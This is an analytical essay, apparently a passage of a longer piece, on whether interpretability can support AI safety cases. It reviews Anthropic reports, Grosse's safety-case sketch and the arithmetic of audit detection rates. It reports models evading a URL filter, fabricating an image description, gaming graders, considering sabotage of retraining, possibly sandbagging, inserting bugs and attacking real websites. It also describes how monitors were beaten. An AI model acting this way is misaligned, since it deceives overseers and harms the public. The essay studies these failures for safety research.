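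The Mythos 5 card does not always meet this standard either. Its summary says the model is aware that some of its actions are transgressive, and some of its case studies use the word "knowingly". How well that word fits depends mostly on the behaviour. In one case, a filter rejected a web address, and the model got around the filter by splitting the address into fragments. The model's visible reasoning described this as checking whether the network was reachable. The NLA's output described it as a deliberate trick, and that diagnosis is sound because it is hard to think of another reason to split the address.

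In another case, the model described an image in detail although it had been given only a placeholder. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was making the content up. This is a good reason to investigate, but it is weaker evidence that the model knew the image was missing, because nothing it did shows that it had noticed. Auditors could rerun the conversation up to that point and ask the model whether it can see an image.

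Anthropic is more careful about two other cases, where its wording appropriately presents the NLA's descriptions as red flags. When someone tried to make the model continue a harmful document, it refused, and the NLA's descriptions indicated that it suspected a test. Anthropic says it cannot tell whether the suspicion contributed to the refusal. In a simulated session about retraining, the model calmly declined to consent and disavowed sabotage, while the NLA described it as weighing sabotage. Anthropic warns that the conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the NLA might produce such phrases even if the model had no such intention.

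The strongest internal evidence in the card concerns graders. In some coding environments used for training, NLA descriptions often indicated awareness of a grader, and probes gave similar results. The researchers then ran the kind of experiment that the macro case lacks, steering a related version of the model away from this awareness. This made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour in these environments also fell. These results support the diagnosis that awareness of a grader contributes to how the model presents its work, but they don't show that it is the only cause. More realistic prompts also reduced these habits, although they lowered the measured awareness only modestly.

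Anthropic says it saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour when it inhibited this awareness, and that the results do not give it cause for concern about the model's alignment. But it also says that a direct test of whether such awareness makes a model more exploitative would steer towards the awareness, and the experiments steered only away from it. Anthropic's reassurance therefore depends largely on the ordinary alignment tests, whose results a model can distort if it recognises that it is being tested.

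Probes that detect no deception would not show that a model is honest, either. Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty and other concerns on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, and investigated the transcripts with the highest scores. Smith and colleagues point out that this kind of detector works on new cases only if deception involves some consistent internal mechanism. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another. The program may find these moves by searching through possible continuations, without any component that represents discovered attacks. If a model arrived at deception in a similar way, no single feature would be active each time, and a probe trained on known cases could miss new ones.

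## What a safety case based on interpretability would have to show

A developer most needs an all-clear when it can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do serious harm. It then has to make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In a 2024 post for Anthropic, Roger Grosse sketched how such an argument might rest on interpretability.

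The sketch concerns a future model that may be able to sabotage its developer's work, behave well only in tests and undermine the systems that monitor it. Ordinary evaluations are of limited use for such a model because it could sabotage them too. Grosse made up the experimental results, optimistically assuming that the research would go well, and thought that none of the post's three sketches fully succeeded. The sketch is still useful because it sets out the evidence needed to declare such a model safe.

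### The 2024 sketch

The developer first trains sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. A weaker model labels the features, and researchers also note which ones activate when they instruct or steer the model to misbehave. They then sort the suspicious features by hand. A feature for deception is a moderate concern, because a single activation usually means little. A feature for the intent to carry out a harmful plan is a high concern. If a high-concern feature activates after release, the system ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

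The developer's two main claims are that the model cannot sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without activating the monitored features, and that it cannot hide its abilities or motives during testing without getting caught. To support the second claim, researchers tell the model either that it is in a test or that nobody is monitoring it, and steer features related to truth so that it treats the statement as true. If it performs and behaves the same way in both conditions, it is probably not adjusting its behaviour to tests.

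In Grosse's safety case, the developer tests the procedure on three model organisms that represent the most plausible kinds of dangerous AI. In the imagined results, features of concern activate whenever an organism misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations, and switching them off prevents the harmful behaviour. A red team that knows the procedure, but not which features the developer monitors, then tries to build a misaligned model that evades it, and fails every time. The case relies on these tests instead of assuming that the features are real parts of the model's computation, which Grosse thinks would be hard to demonstrate.

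This is close to the view that a tested detector does not need a true mechanism, except that the developer also switches the features off, which shows that they help cause the organisms' behaviour. The developer cannot repeat that experiment on the model it wants to release, because that model has not misbehaved and there is nothing for the intervention to prevent.

Three organisms are also a very small sample. A procedure that catches only 37% of such organisms would still have a 5% chance of catching all three. Recording hundreds of misdeeds by each organism would not help much, because one organism's misdeeds probably share a mechanism.

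The autoencoders may also never learn the feature that matters. Grosse proposes measuring how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor, and how many repetitions an autoencoder needs to learn a feature. The developer would then train the autoencoders on enough of the model's training data to be sure they learn any feature involved in a backdoor. This relies on the assumption that a deliberate backdoor needs fewer examples than any natural cause of misalignment. Grosse warns that the required amount of data might be impractical.

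Grosse also concedes that the method would probably work only if a consistent set of features or circuits explains the model's reasoning well. So although the argument does not assume that the features are real, its success may depend on something similar.

### Finding features that almost never activate

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how the developer would find the features of high concern. The monitoring is practical only if these features almost never activate in ordinary use, because the developer would withdraw the model after a handful of activations. But an autoencoder generally learns only features that are active somewhere in its training data, and current methods for labelling a feature automatically need examples of it being active.

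The developer therefore has to look for the features in unusual data. It could use transcripts of another model's harmful behaviour, or study the model before its safety training. It could also instruct the model to behave badly, although a well-trained model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. In each case, the developer has to hope that a feature found in artificial conditions would also be active if the released model misbehaved without being instructed to.

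Features of moderate concern are easier to find, because models often lie harmlessly. A developer could find a deception feature when a model plays a dishonest car salesman, then check whether the same feature activates when a model organism assures a user that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. If it did, that would be useful evidence that the feature carries over, but the developer would need separate evidence for each kind of deception.

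Fiction causes the opposite problem. Grosse points out that a feature for harmful intent could well activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain in Harry Potter. The reply to Goldowsky-Dill accepted that finding the right features was an open problem and suggested a rule combining several features. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and no feature attributes the intent to a fictional character. This rule involves a small claim about a circuit, because it assumes the attribution changes what the model does with the intent. Researchers could test that by suppressing the attribution while the model writes a villain's speech. If the model then starts to act on the villain's plan, the rule has some basis in how the model works. If nothing changes, the rule may only separate one kind of text from another.

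### Proving a negative

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but by 2025 he had changed his mind, partly because it is very hard to prove that something is absent from a model. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but to show that a model contains no deceptive mechanism, they would have to know that they had not missed one. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. Nanda suspects that important abilities such as deception are in the tidy part of a network, not among its many odd special-case rules, but he says he cannot be sure. He is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than about drawing conclusions from a failure to find it.

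Even a figure of 99.99% could be misleading. Researchers usually measure how much they have explained by how much of the model's behaviour they can reproduce on some set of prompts. If none of those prompts contained the rare phrase that switched off the coding assistant's refusals, an explanation that left out the phrase's effect could still score 100%.

A possible way around this is to run only the part of the model that people understand. If that part is good enough to be useful, nobody has to worry about the rest. Nanda responds that a readable copy of the model may contain more than its labels suggest. Sparse autoencoders pass on exact numerical values as well as a list of active features, and some features do not mean quite what researchers think. Current replacement models also lose much of the original's ability.

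Nanda thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, so he does not see this as a reason to abandon interpretability. He recommends combining several imperfect checks that fail in different ways.

### How much a clean audit shows

Some arithmetic shows why red flags and all-clears need such different evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a hidden objective. Its audit detects 60% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would have a hidden objective and the audit would flag 30 of them. It would also flag about 48 of the 950 sound ones. The probability that a flagged model has a hidden objective is therefore

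0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0475) ≈ 39%.

That is nearly eight times the original estimate, and certainly enough to justify an investigation. If the audit finds nothing, the probability is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9025) ≈ 2.2%.

So although the audit gives a very useful warning when it finds something, a clean result reduces the developer's concern by only a little more than half. The table shows how high the audit's detection rate would have to be to reduce it further, assuming the same 5% starting estimate and 5% false alarm rate. The last column gives the number of test models with hidden objectives that the audit would have to catch, without a miss, to establish that detection rate with 95% confidence.

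| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean audit | Test models needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.55% | 29 |
| 95% | 0.28% | 59 |
| 98.2% | 0.1% | 165 |
| 99.82% | 0.01% | about 1,660 |

If the audit missed one model, the number of test models required would rise from 165 to about 260. The test models would also have to be independent of one another and representative of the real case. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours, so it provides far fewer than 56 independent tests.

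Developers can make the task easier by lowering the starting estimate. If evidence about the training data reduces that estimate from 5% to 1%, a detection rate of about 90.6% is enough to reach 0.1%, and testing 31 models without a miss would establish that rate. Developers therefore have good reason to examine how a model acquired its objectives as well as its internals.

Nanda's portfolio can also help a great deal if the checks' misses are independent. Five checks that each detect 60% of hidden objectives would then together miss only about 1% of them, and five clean results would reduce the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 0.07%. However, about 23% of sound models would fail at least one check. A bigger problem is that the misses may not be independent. If all five checks rely on the model representing its objective while it answers the auditors' prompts, they will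 all miss an objective that stays dormant, and the probability will remain close to 5%.

### The cost of a mistake

Interpretability research cannot determine what the 0.1% target should be. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must make value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so someone must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that people should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

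For a release decision, this can be made fairly precise. Let p be the probability that the model has a hidden objective, L the cost of releasing such a model, and B the cost of holding back a sound one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

p × L < (1 − p) × B.

If a bad release is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless delay, p must be below about 0.1%. The 60% audit leaves p at 2.2%, which would justify release only if a bad release were less than about 45 times as harmful as a delay. A catastrophe would presumably be far more harmful than that, although nobody has a reliable figure for L.

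Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. An audit team could do the same and give its 2.2% to the release committee. But to arrive at that number, the team has to judge that its test models are similar enough to the real one, and a mistake in that judgement could also do harm. Rudner had already argued that anyone who assigns a probability is accepting a hypothesis about how strong the evidence is.

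A developer can also accept a larger p if it has other ways to prevent harm. Grosse's second sketch takes this approach, which researchers call AI control. The developer assumes the model may be malicious and limits what it can do. If the chance of a hidden objective is 2.2%, and monitoring would stop 19 out of 20 attempts to act on it, the chance of a successful attempt falls to about 0.1%. But the safeguards must not share a weakness, and a model that can deceive its auditors may be unusually good at deceiving its monitors.

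### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Internal evidence has carried little weight in Anthropic's published reports on risk. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 put the risk of catastrophic sabotage at "very low, but not completely negligible". The report argued that the model was unreliable at long tasks, bad at hiding its reasoning and unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Anthropic did not use interpretability "in any significant way", but expected it to provide firmer assurance later, when models might be able to undermine their evaluations. The company took some reassurance from two exercises in which its audit methods had caught model organisms.

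Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they avoided calling *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a safety case because the name might suggest that they were claiming to have met a level of risk fixed in advance, whereas they were describing the risk as they found it. The distinction is sensible, but it leaves open what they would have done if the risk had been higher.

Anthropic's next report, in February 2026, included a subsection titled "Exploratory interpretability investigations". Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Claude Mythos Preview and rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. The company considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also more capable and more widely used for unsupervised work. It said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of interpretability work on recent models.

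The update uses internal evidence for one fairly specific purpose. Suppressing the model's recognition of tests had modest effects, which Anthropic counts as some evidence against misbehaviour that depends on the situation seeming real. But it says it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal such misbehaviour. Its main safeguard is monitoring its own staff's use of the model, since those situations are real. Interpretability has no entry of its own in the update's table of mitigating factors for six routes to serious harm.

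Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview has no well-hidden objective relies mostly on the model's limited ability to keep secrets. In one test, the model had to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. When it wrote out long reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic concludes that the model probably could not have concealed a consistent misaligned goal across the whole assessment, but cannot rule out that it deliberately did badly on the test. Internal evidence could help more with this problem than it does now. If researchers found the mechanism by which a model organism underperforms on purpose, they could look for signs of it during tests of secrecy.

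The update also describes a failed audit. Anthropic's auditors had looked for flaws in model organisms in four exercises. They succeeded in the first three but missed the flaw in the most recent, where the model inserted bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions that shared a memory file. If the four exercises were a random sample, which they are not, three successes in four would be consistent with a detection rate as low as 25%. There is even less evidence about false alarms. One of the exercises included two benign models, and the auditors did not flag either.

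Anthropic notes that its ordinary monitoring did detect harmful behaviour by the model the auditors missed, and that its staff do not currently use models in a way that would trigger such behaviour. This limits the danger but does not make an all-clear more reliable. An interpretability tool might well have missed the flaw too if the auditors had run it only on single sessions in which the mechanism was inactive.

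In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the new report claim by claim. The individual claims imply a very low risk, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them. Rudner would probably have approved of that change.

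The most important of these claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and the company accepts that many of the others would fail without it. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true but the evidence for it is weak, because it comes from evaluations that a covertly capable model might recognise. He thinks evidence from NLAs provides some reassurance. Internal evidence therefore now supports a central premise of the argument, but NLA descriptions are among the least confirmed evidence that interpretability offers. They would need a measured miss rate, because the reassurance comes from what they do not mention.

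Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice a badly misaligned model. In one evaluation, a model had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, three of which led to attacks on real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

Researchers can learn about a model's motives without a circuit explanation, as an incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows. The model went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its reasoning, it repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make this evidence harder to ignore and ran the model again. It still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so the belief in a simulation does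 not seem to have been the main reason for the attack. The researchers could run this experiment only because they already had a transcript of the misconduct, and someone claiming that a model is safe would not have one.

### Arguments that behavioural tests are not enough

By May 2026 the dispute had extended to regulation, with the argument that behavioural tests alone cannot verify what regulators ask developers to show. A sound assistant and one with a hidden trigger can pass the same tests, so a developer who must show that a model has no hidden objective seems to need evidence from inside it.

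This argument is right that the difference between the two assistants matters because testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. If the assistants gave the same answers to every input, the difference would hardly matter for a release decision. But interpretability tools also miss most inputs when auditors run them only on test prompts, where a trigger can stay inactive.

Internal evidence is much more promising for catching an assistant that behaves well because it detects a test. Such an assistant must distinguish tests from real use during the test itself, so the mechanism that does this is active then, even if the answers look normal. Auditors therefore have a chance of finding it and switching it off. This makes Grosse's claim about hiding motives during testing a better target for interpretability than a general claim that no dangerous plan exists.

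Behavioural testers can also do more than ask questions and read the answers. Nanda suggests editing a model's written reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that it is not in a test. Researchers could also put the same questions to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies. These methods might catch a model that passes ordinary tests. But they give the developer a detection rate only for the cases it thought to try, so they are not verification in the strict sense either.

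### Criticism from safety engineers

Some safety engineers distrust safety cases even for much simpler machines. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its operators had a safety case, but in his official 2009 review Charles Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

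Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this kind of failure is predictable, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

This criticism applies fairly strongly to AI. Anthropic argues, in part, that earlier models trained in similar ways did not turn out to have dangerous goals. That is real evidence, but it resembles the assumption about the Nimrod, and it gets weaker with each large jump in ability, which is why Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview. Interpretability could make the problem worse, because people who already expect a model to be safe can cite an impressively clear diagram of a harmless mechanism.

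One remedy is outside criticism, such as the review of the 2025 pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on nonpublic evidence that METR obtained while following up Anthropic's arguments. Bowman and colleagues report that both METR and an internal review team agreed with the pilot's overall risk level but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. For the Mythos Preview update, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's AI use. The monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a person. Anthropic argues that the model is unlikely to find such strategies without knowing the monitors' weaknesses. That may well be true, but the company now knows that its monitoring depends on it. An interpretability safety case would need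 the same kind of testing, by people whose job is to build an unsafe model that the tools classify as safe.

### What a confirmed mechanism would add

Suppose a developer tests its audit on 165 model organisms without a miss. On paper, a clean result then reduces the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to the target of 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that hidden objectives in real models work differently and the audit cannot detect them, the probability after a clean result is about 0.64%, more than six times the target. Even if the audit were perfect on the organisms, the developer could reach 0.1% only by reducing that 10% chance to below about 1.8%, and testing more organisms of the same kind would not reduce it.

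Confirmed mechanisms are most valuable here, because they bear on whether the detection rate applies to the model awaiting release. For example, researchers might find that organisms with different objectives, planted in different ways, all rely on the same component to recognise tests. If the production model also has that component, and interventions on it have the same effects, researchers have a reason to expect the audit to work on that model. The evidence would be stronger if the component were also active in a few flaws that nobody had planted. This would not prove that every hidden objective uses the component, but it could reduce a 10% doubt considerably. A confirmed difference would be just as informative, because it would show that the detection rate does not apply.

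Knowledge of mechanisms could also show whether several checks are likely to fail together. If two different tools, such as an NLA and a probe, respond to the same state, a model without that state will get past both, so the developer should count them as little more than one check. Without some knowledge of what each tool responds to, the developer would need many misses to measure how often both tools miss together, and good tools produce very few.

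But a confirmed circuit cannot replace the detection rate, because researchers might know exactly how one kind of deception works and still not know how often their search would miss another. An all-clear also doesn't require a complete explanation of the model. A developer could reasonably rely on a detector it only partly understood if it had a large and varied set of test models, good evidence that those models resembled the real one, and monitoring that failed in different ways from the audit. Nobody has published evidence of that quality for a production model.

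A narrower claim is much easier to support. Suppose auditors confirm the circuit through which the coding assistant's estimate of the grader's score makes it delete tests, and engineers retrain the assistant to remove that circuit. The auditors can then check whether the circuit is gone, whether anything has taken over its function, and whether the deletions return under the conditions that used to cause them. If the assistant passes these checks, they could tell the release committee that this mechanism no longer operates in the conditions they tested. To support the original memo's claim that the assistant has no mechanism of any kind that makes it behave better in tests, they would still need the 165 test models, or an equivalent combination of other evidence, and a good reason to think that the assistant resembles those models.
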